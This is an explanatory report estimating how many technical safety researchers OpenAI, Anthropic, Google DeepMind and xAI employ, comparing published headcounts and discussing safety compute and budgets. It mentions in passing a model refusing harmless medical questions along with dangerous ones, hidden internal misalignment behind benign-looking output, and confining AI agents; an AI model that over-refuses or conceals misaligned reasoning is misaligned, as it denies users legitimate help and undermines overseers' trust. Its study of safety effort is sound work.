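# How many technical safety researchers frontier AI labs employ, and how that compares with their safety budgets

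## What counts as a technical safety researcher, and what counts as a safety budget?

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of their researchers do capability research, which aims to make the models more powerful. Others do technical safety research, which aims to make the models behave as intended and to detect when they do not.

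The labs say safety is central to their work. For example, the first pillar of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* is a world in which "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Outsiders count safety researchers and safety spending to see how much effort the labs are making to back up such statements.

The published counts differ several-fold, and a good part of the gap comes from definitions, so those have to come first.

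### Kinds of safety work

At least seven kinds of work are called safety at these companies. Alignment work tries to give models the goals and conduct that their developers intend. Interpretability explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. One reason it counts as safety work is that it might reveal misalignment that can't be seen in the model's answers. Anthropic adopted a definition of misalignment in its August 2026 risk report that covers such cases, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and mostly likes it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Roughly, a computation inside the model is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, and if it could plausibly influence the output, even if the output looks benign.

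Dangerous-capability evaluation measures what harm a model could do if people misused it or if it acted on its own. According to Anthropic's *Research* page, the company's Frontier Red Team does this for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems.

Safeguards are the engineering that stops users from misusing a released model, such as filters that block requests and software that monitors accounts. Trust and safety staff apply the lab's usage rules to individual cases by reviewing suspicious accounts and deciding which to close. Security staff keep intruders out of the lab's systems and stop thieves from copying the model. Policy staff deal with governments and write the company's positions and rules.

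Almost everyone would count alignment and interpretability as research. For other work, a useful test is the definition that government statisticians already use. The OECD's *Glossary, Annexes and Complementary Material*, which accompanies the manual behind most rich countries' research statistics, defines research and development as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge", along with work that devises new applications of existing knowledge. The OECD includes knowledge of culture and society, so a policy analyst who studies how countries regulate AI is also doing research, but it isn't technical safety research because its subject is governments, not the behaviour of models. A technical safety researcher's work must therefore produce new knowledge or methods, and it must be about how AI models behave or could misbehave.

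### Hard cases

An engineer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests may well work with the alignment researchers at Anthropic. The company describes those researchers as developing "methods, environments, and datasets" for training its model, Claude, to be helpful, harmless and honest, and the same team tests whether the models stay honest and harmless. At another lab, the same engineer could work in safeguards, since refusals help stop misuse, or in the product group that prepares each release.

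An engineer's daily work is a better guide than their team to whether they are doing research. If a model refuses harmless medical questions along with dangerous ones, an engineer looking for a training method that separates the two is doing research by the OECD's test. An engineer who applies an existing training method to a new model is doing production work, however much the public benefits from it.

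Evaluation work splits in the same way, between designing the first credible test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack unaided, which adds to knowledge, and rerunning that test before every release, which is quality control. A stricter definition would exclude evaluators altogether, because a test of what a model can do doesn't show whether it behaves as intended. Most counts include them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), a census of organisations in the field, classes evaluation and AI-security groups as technical safety and lists governance and advocacy groups separately as non-technical.

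Some safeguards work is research, even though it can look like plain engineering. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for discovering such weaknesses. Anthropic wrote at the time that "this is a research problem and progress may be hard to predict", according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The team built an automated attack system, compared it with bounties that ran between April and September on the biological-weapons filters, and finished in October, about three months early. An organisation chart could list the people who did this research under "safeguards" alongside a colleague who keeps the filters running overnight, which is not research.

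Team names also don't help much in deciding whether trust and safety or security work counts as safety research. Anthropic's older statement *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* listed both among six teams "driving internal research areas", next to Alignment and Interpretability. It added that a member of technical staff from outside all six, a former UK government official, was leading the company's red-teaming for national-security threats. An outsider could not have identified this as safety research from the person's team or job title. In security, an engineer who designs the confinement in which an AI agent works is also hard to classify. The work is ordinary security if it keeps thieves out but at least arguably safety research if it keeps the agent in, and a good design may do both.

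Research on society is hard to separate from policy work. Anthropic calls Societal Impacts "a technical research team" and says that it explores how people use AI in the real world and works closely with the company's Policy and Safeguards teams. The work is technical research, but most of it is about users. A strict count leaves out such a team, except for members who study the model's own behaviour.

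Safety research is hardest to separate from capability research, because the same work can be both. A model that follows its developers' intentions more closely is safer and usually more useful, and customers pay for the usefulness. To slow AI development, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that labs move computing power away from capability work and publish the split. They count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

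Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take a similar view. They would much rather label harmless work "capabilities" than let capability work escape the label, since companies under a limit have a strong incentive to redescribe what they do. They note that treating everything an AI company does as capability work would be a perfectly robust definition, but they reject it because it would leave labs no room to spend freely on safety.

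Being that strict makes sense for a limit on computing power, but it goes too far for counting people, because it would exclude much of alignment training and some of the researchers whom everyone in the field regards as safety researchers. But labs are tempted to relabel here too, because a lab that wants to look careful gains from every capability researcher it can describe as working on safety. The most workable rule is probably to classify researchers by the main purpose of their job and report the doubtful cases separately.

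### An invented lab

The table uses invented numbers for a hypothetical lab with 5,000 employees. The lab's safety-related staff fall into five groups, which the table adds one at a time, starting with the groups that are most clearly research.

| Group | People in the group | Running total | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | 50 | 50 | 1% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluators | 60 | 110 | 2.2% |
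| Safeguards engineers | 90 | 200 | 4% |
| Trust and safety staff | 200 | 400 | 8% |
| Policy staff | 50 | 450 | 9% |

A spokesperson for this lab could truthfully say that 450 people work on safety. A critic could reply, just as truthfully, that 50 do. They would be ninefold apart without disagreeing about a single employee. The biggest jump comes from trust and safety, where research is rarest, so anyone who meets a large figure for a lab's "safety team" should first ask whether it includes the people who review accounts. (Security staff are not in the table at all, and a lab that counted them would report more still.)

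In this example, a defensible count of technical safety researchers ranges from 50 to somewhat under 200. The lower figure includes only people working on alignment and interpretability. The upper figure adds evaluators and the safeguards engineers who do research, though an outsider usually cannot tell which engineers do.

### Heads, hours and denominators

Now suppose that, in addition to the invented lab's full-time safety specialists, 100 of its capability researchers each spend one day a week on safety. Do they count as safety researchers?

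Statisticians deal with this by keeping two measures. Headcount is the number of people. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full-time work, or part-time work by several people that adds up to the same amount. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) distinguishes headcount from FTEs, researchers from technicians and other supporting staff, and a lab's own employees from outside contributors such as contractors.

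The 100 part-timers each spend one day in five on safety, or 0.2 FTE, so together they add 20 FTE to the 50 full-time alignment and interpretability researchers. The lab then has 70 FTE, or 1.4% of its staff if everybody else works full time. A headcount gives 150 people, or 3%, if it includes everyone who does any safety work, and 50 if it includes only the dedicated teams. Time that dedicated researchers spend on other work should also be subtracted. An alignment researcher who spends half the year helping to ship a product is 0.5 FTE of safety research, but would appear as one person on a list of team members.

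FTE is the better measure of effort, but calculating it requires records of how people spend their time, which outsiders do not have. McAleese reports FTEs but includes only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. When a reader found the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly small, McAleese conceded that large numbers of staff who sometimes work on safety could raise the effective total considerably.

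The safety staff share is safety staff divided by all staff, unless the text gives another base. Suppose the invented lab has 2,500 technical staff, of whom 1,000 are researchers and the rest mostly engineers. The same 50 people are 1% of all staff, 2% of technical staff and 5% of research staff. Research staff is the natural base for measuring how a lab divides its scientific talent between safety and capability. The number of all staff is the easiest to find, but a share based on it can change for reasons unrelated to research. If the lab hires 1,000 salespeople, its safety share falls from 1% to about 0.8% although nobody has left the safety team.

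People also accidentally count staff in the numerator who are not in the denominator. Dividing all 200 evaluators, safeguards engineers and researchers by the 1,000 research staff gives 20%, which is too high because many of the safeguards engineers are not among the 1,000.

### Four kinds of money

A lab's safety budget is what it spends on pay and computing power ("compute") for its own safety work. Labs also fund outside researchers and pledge future funding. Announcements tend to combine these three amounts, which should be listed in separate columns.

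Pay at these companies includes salaries, bonuses and a good deal of stock. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts stock-based pay when it breaks down company spending into R&D compute, other compute, staffing and other costs. It could not separate out Anthropic's staffing costs even for the whole company, let alone for a safety team. An outsider estimating safety pay has to multiply an uncertain headcount by an assumed salary, and the estimate has every problem in the table above.

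Compute is a separate matter because spending on it can far exceed pay. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was running at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. One per cent of that would be $400 million. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year (an invented round number), that would pay for 400 researchers, eight times the core team of the imaginary lab. So a small safety team can have a larger budget than a big one that has few chips for its experiments.

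Compute is also easier to check than people's time. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it allocates compute, among other things. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's reason, which is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". This is true of the quantity of compute, since a log of chip use records how many hours a job took. But somebody still has to decide whether the job was safety research, which again means separating safety research from capability research.

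Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Under the fixed-share rules that Gan tested, a lab loses little by committing to a share for safety before it knows how well safety research will work, unless safety work also advances capability.

Compute figures also depend on the denominator. R&D compute is what a lab uses to research and develop models, as opposed to serving customers, and the safety compute share is the part of R&D compute that goes to safety work. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with a made-up disclosure in which capability R&D takes 64% of all compute, non-capability R&D takes 4%, and filters that detect misuse take another 4%. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. The non-capability work is then 4% of all compute but about 6% of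 R&D compute. A lab that added the filters could report 8% of all compute for "safety", although running filters on customers' traffic is the computing equivalent of trust and safety work and belongs outside R&D.

Even the 6% is only a proxy for safety research. Dean and Larsen's strict rule excludes alignment work that also improves the model, and it could include harmless product development unrelated to safety.

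A lab's outside donations pay for research at universities and non-profits. They may do more good per dollar than another hire at the lab, but the people they support appear in another organisation's headcount, so adding the grants to the lab's own budget would make its safety staff look better funded than they are. Gifts in kind may also be overstated, because a lab that gives researchers free use of its models will probably value the gift at the price customers pay, though providing it may cost much less.

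A pledge is a promise of future money or compute. If the invented lab pledges $100 million in donations over five years and has paid out $10 million, its donations so far are $10 million and its unspent pledge is $90 million. If the pledge is for the lab's own research, it counts toward the safety budget only as the lab pays the salaries or runs the chips. A pledged share of compute also has to specify the total it is a share of and the period it covers, because a fifth of the chips a lab owns today could be a small fraction of what it will own in four years.

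## How do outsiders count safety researchers, and what totals do they get?

Outsiders can't see a lab's time records, so they count safety researchers from public sources such as team pages, LinkedIn profiles, papers and job adverts. Two published totals cover several frontier labs at once. McAleese's census, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, gives a total of 85 full-time equivalents at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as of September 2025. Six months later, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Her total was about 373 for the same three labs and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. xAI accounts for only two or three of those people, so including it explains almost none of the more than fourfold difference between the totals.

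### McAleese's census

McAleese first estimated the size of the field in 2022. He listed the organisations working on AI safety, estimated how many full-time researchers each one had, and added about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees outside those organisations. He arrived at roughly 300 people in technical work and 100 in non-technical work such as governance.

The figures for individual labs were uncertain. McAleese doubled his estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind from 5 to 10 each after readers commented, while another reader doubted that OpenAI had even 10 people working fully on long-term risks. Around the same time, the careers charity 80,000 Hours also estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, but its 90% confidence interval ran from 100 to 1,500.

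The 2025 dataset is larger. It covers 70 technical organisations with 629 FTEs, of which three had closed, leaving 67 active organisations and 604 FTEs. (The table in the post gives a total of 645, but its rows add up to 629. The higher number seems to be left over from an earlier version that listed one group, Apart Research, twice.)

McAleese lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, for a total of 90, or 15% of the active total. The largest entry in the dataset is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, has 31, one more than DeepMind. If these numbers are right, about six in seven technical safety researchers work outside the companies that build the most capable models.

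That result is surprising, and the method probably explains much of it. For each organisation, McAleese checked the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". This should work fairly well for a small non-profit, where the team page lists nearly everyone and most of them work on safety. A lab with thousands of employees has no such page, and McAleese relied partly on the labs' published research agendas to find their full-time safety teams. So he counted most of the staff at the specialist organisations but only the visible specialists at the labs. One reader objected that the total measures how many people work at AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed that he was using this as a proxy for the size of the field.

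Readers who corrected individual technical entries mostly gave higher figures. One thought DeepMind's safety team had passed 40 people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the dataset lists at 10 FTEs, said the true figure was about 18. McAleese also acknowledged that he might be underestimating Anthropic and DeepMind because both had grown so quickly.

Another reader argued more generally that the count is too low. McAleese's 2022 figures implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 figures put the number for that year above 100. If each new search finds people who had already been in the field for years, the latest search has presumably missed some too. The reader suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher than the current total, which would put it between 900 and 1,200.

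McAleese replied that he had added organisations since 2022, which fits the reader's explanation. But he had also changed how he modelled past years, which raised the old figures even though no one had found more researchers. The 50 to 100% allowance is therefore a guess based on a partly spurious pattern. It is still reasonable, because the corrections for DeepMind (at least a third) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (80%) are about that size.

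### Is safety research growing more slowly than capability research?

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his yearly totals and found that technical safety FTEs grew by 21% a year. This growth rate is much less reliable than the headcounts behind it, because he assumed each organisation had always been its present size. For example, he counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from its founding in 2010 and 40 at Anthropic from its founding in 2021.

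A reader who was around in 2015 thought at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI that year. The model estimates about 50, which McAleese accepted was too high. Overcounting the early years makes growth look slower. Reaching 604 people in 2025 requires growth of 28% a year from a 2015 count of 50, but 35% from a count of 30.

Under the assumption that every organisation has a constant size, the total can rise only when a new organisation opens. A lab that tripled its safety team between 2021 and 2025 would show no growth. The 21% therefore measures how quickly people started safety organisations, weighted by how big those organisations are today. It doesn't measure hiring at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

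McAleese's 2022 model more realistically had each organisation grow steadily from its founding to its 2022 size, which gave overall growth of 28% a year. Extended to 2025, the model predicts 484 FTEs, a fifth below the 604 he later counted. His two headline totals, about 300 and then about 600 three years later, give growth of 26% a year. Some of that growth will be due to better searching.

One reader compared safety research's 21% growth rate with that of capability research, which they thought was growing by 30 to 40% a year. They pointed out that OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years (41% a year). If safety research grew at 21% a year and capability research at 35%, the number of safety researchers per capability researcher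 would halve in a little over six years.

Safety may be falling behind, but these growth rates are too rough to show it. The company figures count all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, and most machine-learning papers have little to do with frontier models. The more realistic estimates of safety's growth are between 26 and 35%, which overlaps with the reader's range for capabilities.

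### Olson's count

Olson's column appeared on 18 March 2026. Mentat reports that she found roughly 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at the four labs, or 3.4%.

According to Mentat, Olson does not explain in her column how she counted or define a safety role. Her wording suggests a wide definition. She writes of "safety-oriented roles" rather than researchers, and the dangers she lists at the start include ordinary errors and harm to users' mental health. Safeguards, policy, and trust and safety staff do much of the work on those problems.

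The 3.4% is a share of all employees. In an earlier column, reposted as *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (Olson, 2026), Olson put Anthropic's headcount at roughly 2,000. That would leave about 9,000 people at the other three companies.

The labs also vary widely around that average. Mentat mentions about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those numbers went into Olson's total, Anthropic and DeepMind together account for the remaining 170 or so.

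### Why Olson's total is four times McAleese's

Setting the counts side by side shows where most of the gap is.

| Lab | McAleese, September 2025 | Olson, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 70 | about 170, by subtraction |
| xAI | not listed | 2 or 3 |
| Total | 85 | about 373 |

The totals differ by 288 people, and OpenAI accounts for 185 of them, or nearly two-thirds. Olson's figure is 13 times McAleese's for OpenAI and about two and a half times McAleese's for Anthropic and DeepMind.

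A more recent figure comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where testimony ended on 13 May 2026 (Miller, 2026). About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to the account of Zico Kolter's testimony in The Verge's live blog, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Kolter chairs a four-person committee that can block the release of OpenAI models it finds unsafe (Fortune, 2025).

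Kolter described a safety systems team that works on guardrails and evaluations, a preparedness team that handles the company's framework for severe risks, and an alignment team that helps train models to follow human values. A model policy team writes the document that sets out how models should behave, and other teams carry out investigations. Some of these people are clearly technical safety researchers, but investigators and the engineers who keep guardrails running usually aren't. McAleese's count of 15 probably includes few people other than the alignment researchers.

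People who worry mainly about extreme risks use an even narrower definition of safety researcher. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said that nearly half of the company's staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of superpowerful AI had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Departures like these could halve a count based on this definition but barely change a broader count.

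The difference in dates leaves most of the gap unexplained. If the three labs' safety teams grew at McAleese's 21% a year, his 85 people would have become 94 by the time Olson published. That rate is a poor guide to the labs, but a much higher one doesn't close the gap either. OpenAI's whole workforce grew about tenfold in four years, or 78% a year, and at that pace the 85 would have become 113.

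Another cause of the gap is that McAleese missed some people. If the true number is 50 to 100% higher than his 94, as his reader suggested, the total is between 140 and 187. The 373 is still 2 to 2.7 times larger, most likely because it uses a wider definition of safety work.

| Step | Multiply by | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's count for three labs | – | 85 |
| Six months of growth at 21% a year | 1.1 | 94 |
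| People McAleese may have missed | 1.5 to 2 | 140 to 187 |
| Whatever is left, mostly definition | 2 to 2.7 | 373 |

The last row is a remainder, so it also includes the two or three people at xAI and any errors in Olson's count. With the faster growth rate, the remainder would shrink to between 1.6 and 2.2.

Policy staff can't account for much of the difference. McAleese's non-technical list has 10 governance people each at OpenAI and DeepMind, which would raise his total for the labs from 85 to only 105. Most of the difference must come from people working on evaluations, safeguards, and trust and safety.

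Adjusting for growth and missed people raises McAleese's count for Anthropic and DeepMind from 70 to between 116 and 154. That isn't far from the 170 that subtraction leaves for Olson, so the two counts may hardly disagree for those labs. For OpenAI, the same adjustments raise McAleese's count from 15 to between 25 and 33, but the 200 is still six to eight times as large. Either McAleese missed far more people at OpenAI than elsewhere, or the 200 consists mostly of people he would never have counted. Kolter's list of teams makes the second explanation more likely, although both could be partly true.

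A count of 85 technical safety researchers at these labs is probably too low, and 373 is probably too high. The range of 140 to 187 is a better guess, but it depends on a reader's hunch about how many people McAleese missed.

### Counting from profiles and papers

Some counts start from individual people instead of organisations. AI Watch is a public database of people in AI safety and the positions they hold. Its compilers note that most positions haven't yet been categorised by how they relate to safety, so users can't easily separate researchers from everyone else. In 2022 a reader of McAleese's post complained that the database also lacked several well-known researchers and whole organisations. The 80,000 Hours estimate of 300 people drew on AI Watch, which may be one reason for the estimate's very wide confidence interval.

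LinkedIn covers far more people, but they write their own profiles and may not update them when they change teams. Job titles are also a weak guide, and not only in safety work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* that existing measures of AI workers often lump together roles that need quite different skills.

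Author lists are better evidence that somebody has done safety research. But a paper's authors can include academics, interns and a capability researcher who helped with a single experiment, and the lists omit an engineer who spends all year on an unpublished monitoring system. Counting authors can also lead to double counting. McAleese used authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, to estimate the number of independent researchers in 2022, until a reader pointed out that several of the top authors worked at organisations he had already counted. He then looked up each author from the previous six months by hand.

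Outsiders can also count the publications themselves. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, and counted it as safety if that was more likely than not. The estimated safety share rose over time at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind. It fell at Anthropic, which Finke called the biggest surprise in the data.

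The fall at Anthropic may not be real. A reader pointed out that the company publishes many of its safety results only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had not searched, and Finke agreed to add it in a new version. Another reader noted that labs don't publish most of their research on making language models more capable, while DeepMind freely publishes work on the natural sciences. Better searching can't find unpublished work, so the published total leaves out much of the research that safety should be compared with, and a lab could raise its safety share just by keeping more capability research secret.

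Finke acknowledges this, describing the result as an accurate measurement of something whose connection to the real question is doubtful. One proposed improvement is to weight each publication by its number of authors, which would bring the measure closer to a headcount but wouldn't solve the secrecy problem.

### Counting from job adverts

Job adverts show where a company wants to grow. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, examined openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepMind in early March 2026, about two weeks before Olson's column. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, making them the largest category at both.

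Research of every kind made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson give no separate figure for safety roles. Safeguards and trust and safety jobs may fall into other categories, so safety roles could exceed 7% of OpenAI's openings.

The percentages are also hard to convert into numbers of people. OpenAI's 21 openings for its chip project made up 3% of its listings, so it must have had about 700 listings in all and roughly 50 in research. But as Denain and Hutcheson warn, one advert for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. Fifty listings could mean a few dozen new researchers or several hundred. You also can't tell the size of the existing team from adverts, because twenty openings could be for a large group that is expanding or for one that doesn't exist yet.

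The adverts do show that the denominator is changing. Much of the growth in sales hiring came from technical staff who help customers use AI. Their share of openings rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Filling these jobs would tend to lower a figure like Olson's 3.4%, even if the safety teams stayed the same size.

Sales staff also distort comparisons between labs. Google's sales organisation sells DeepMind's Gemini models, so DeepMind needs few salespeople of its own, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have to employ theirs. Safety researchers could therefore make up a larger share of total staff at DeepMind, even if all three labs split their researchers between safety and capabilities in the same way.

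## How many safety researchers has OpenAI employed?

Outside counts of safety researchers differ most for OpenAI, and the company does not seem to have published a number that would resolve the difference. The available figures come from a former employee, a board member's court testimony, and outsiders working mostly from public sources.

| Date | Safety staff | Whom the figure covers | Who gave it, and how they knew |
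|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 | Full-time technical safety researchers | McAleese, estimating from outside |
| Early 2024 | about 30 | Staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence | Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI until April 2024 |
| August 2024 | about 16 | The same group | Kokotajlo, four months after he left |
| September 2025 | 15 | Full-time technical safety researchers | McAleese, from public sources |
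| March 2026 | about 200 | Safety staff, with no definition | Olson's column, as Mentat summarises it; method unknown |
| May 2026 | about 200 | People who work on safety | Kolter, a board member, testifying in court |

The series jumps from 15 to about 200 in six months. Nobody has reported enough hiring to explain this, so most of the jump is probably because the later figures use a wider definition.

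### The Superalignment team

OpenAI was losing safety-minded researchers before outsiders tried to count them. According to Fortune (2025), Dario Amodei, then its vice president of research, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several other researchers, partly over concerns that the company was putting commercial success ahead of safety. He founded Anthropic the following year.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its best-known safety team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with the alignment researcher Jan Leike. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that both resigned in May 2024 and that OpenAI closed the team after less than a year.

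Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. If he was right, the Superalignment team can't have had many more than 30 members. It probably had fewer, because other people, perhaps including Kokotajlo himself, worked on AGI safety outside the team.

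Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks to lead a team with a very similar agenda, including scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check) and using AI to automate alignment research. Sutskever founded his own company. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, also joined Anthropic that year, and Fortune (2024) reported that he and Sutskever had both left to concentrate on safe AI. According to Kokotajlo, some of the remaining Superalignment staff joined other teams at OpenAI where they could do similar work. Some of the team's research therefore continued after it closed, but the researchers became harder for outsiders to find.

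### From about 30 people to about 16

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained at OpenAI. He said the others had left gradually, "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

He had joined OpenAI in 2022, so he had worked with the original group. The figure of 16 is less certain because he had been gone for four months, although he still had friends doing AGI safety work there. He was also a critic of the company, and he decided whom to count in the group.

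The fall is easier to check. Going from 30 to 16 takes 14 departures, and Goldman names ten people who had left: Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Kokotajlo would be the eleventh if he counted himself. These people account for most of the drop, so an error of two or three wouldn't change the overall finding much.

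An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems," believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. In the reply as Goldman quotes it, the spokesperson didn't dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or offer different ones.

Others soon stretched the claim. By October 2024, Fortune was writing that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had departed. But Kokotajlo hadn't counted the people who, as Goldman had pointed out, worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models, and nobody had shown that half of them had left.

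Kokotajlo also alleged that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying sides of the company had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. If he is right, a method that relies partly on published work, like McAleese's, would miss more people at OpenAI than at a lab that publishes freely. That may be one reason McAleese's 2025 figure for OpenAI was half his figure for Google DeepMind.

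### Teams that closed or changed leaders

OpenAI disbanded both its Superalignment and AGI readiness teams in 2024. Rosie Campbell, who had joined the AGI readiness team in 2021, left after it closed. She testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the push to bring products to market had compromised OpenAI's commitment to safety, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

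The same year, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, the head of its preparedness team, to a job on AI reasoning, with safety as what Fortune calls "a related part of the job". The preparedness team assesses severe risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons. Moves like this make safety researchers hard to count, because Madry stayed at the company but would still be included only under a broad definition. OpenAI was advertising for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, at a salary of about $550,000, and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

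OpenAI also created a mission alignment team in 2024, to keep AGI development true to the company's founding aim of benefiting humanity. The team had seven members when OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, which cites the newsletter Platformer. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* reports that the other members moved to different jobs at OpenAI. This is a rare exact figure for a team's size, but we can't tell from it how many members were technical researchers or how many continued safety work afterwards.

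Two other departures made the news around then. In January, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, whom Tech Brew describes as a safety executive, accusing her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. In February, research scientist Zoë Hitzig resigned over OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Both cases bear on how OpenAI treats its users, but neither clearly changes the number of technical safety researchers.

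### Where the figure of 200 comes from

The number was in circulation before Kolter gave it in court. Mentat's summary of Olson's March 2026 column already gives roughly 200 people at OpenAI. It says the comparison with xAI's two or three "has been reported", so the figure may be older still. It is unclear who first produced it, or how.

Kolter's testimony two months later is better evidence. He is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, and as chair of its safety committee he has good reason to know who does safety work. But OpenAI's safety record was an issue at the trial, so a large number suited the company. He may also have been repeating a figure from the press or a briefing.

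The live-blog post that reported his testimony, Hayden Field's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, doesn't give the size of any team he listed, and it's only an inference that the teams add up to the 200. The table gives estimates of how much of each team's work is technical safety research.

| Team | Its work, as Kolter described it | How much is technical safety research? |
|---|---|---|
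| Alignment | Helps train models to follow human values | Nearly all |
| Preparedness | Handles the framework for severe risks | Probably much of it, where staff design new tests |
| Safety systems | Guardrails and evaluations | Some; running existing filters is not |
| Model policy | Writes the document on how models should behave | Probably little |
| Investigations | Unspecified | Probably little |

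Kolter also said that other teams were now doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI readiness used to do. This agrees with what Kokotajlo had said about colleagues who moved, so some AGI safety researchers are probably spread across the rows of the table.

His testimony is the closest thing to a figure from OpenAI itself in 2026. When journalists asked about its safety teams in August and October, the company named leaders and described its policies and commitments, but gave no headcount.

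### How 200 and 16 can both be right

If the group of 16 that remained by Kokotajlo's count had grown by 78% a year, as fast as OpenAI's whole workforce, it would have reached about 44 people over the 21 months to May 2026. That growth rate is a generous assumption for a group that had just lost half its members. Even so, more than 150 of the 200 would be doing work that Kokotajlo wasn't counting.

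Most of them presumably do the other work on Kolter's list. Someone worried about a future system escaping human control might leave out nearly all of them, while someone worried about a chatbot encouraging a teenager's delusions would count many of them first.

The number of technical safety researchers is between the two figures. If OpenAI has 16 to 44 people on long-term alignment, and between a quarter and a half of the remaining safety staff do research, the total is about 60 to 120. This range is rough because the quarter and the half are guesses. Adjusting McAleese's narrower count gives a much lower range of 25 to 33.

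### Safety staff as a share of the company

According to Evans (2026), the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, "across every function". That would be 78% growth in about nine months, whereas the company had previously taken a year to grow that much.

Two hundred safety staff are 4.4% of a workforce of 4,500. OpenAI had presumably hired more people by the time Kolter testified in May, so the share was probably a little lower. If the workforce reached 8,000 and the safety staff stayed at 200, the share would fall to 2.5%. To keep it at 4.4%, OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff, 156 more than it had.

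No public report says how many of the planned hires were for safety. Intelligibberish reports that they were to go mainly into product development, engineering, research and sales, and treats the absence of safety from that list as a bad sign. This is weak evidence, since "research" and "engineering" could both include safety jobs. The 8,000 figure was also only a plan, so it doesn't show how many people OpenAI hired.

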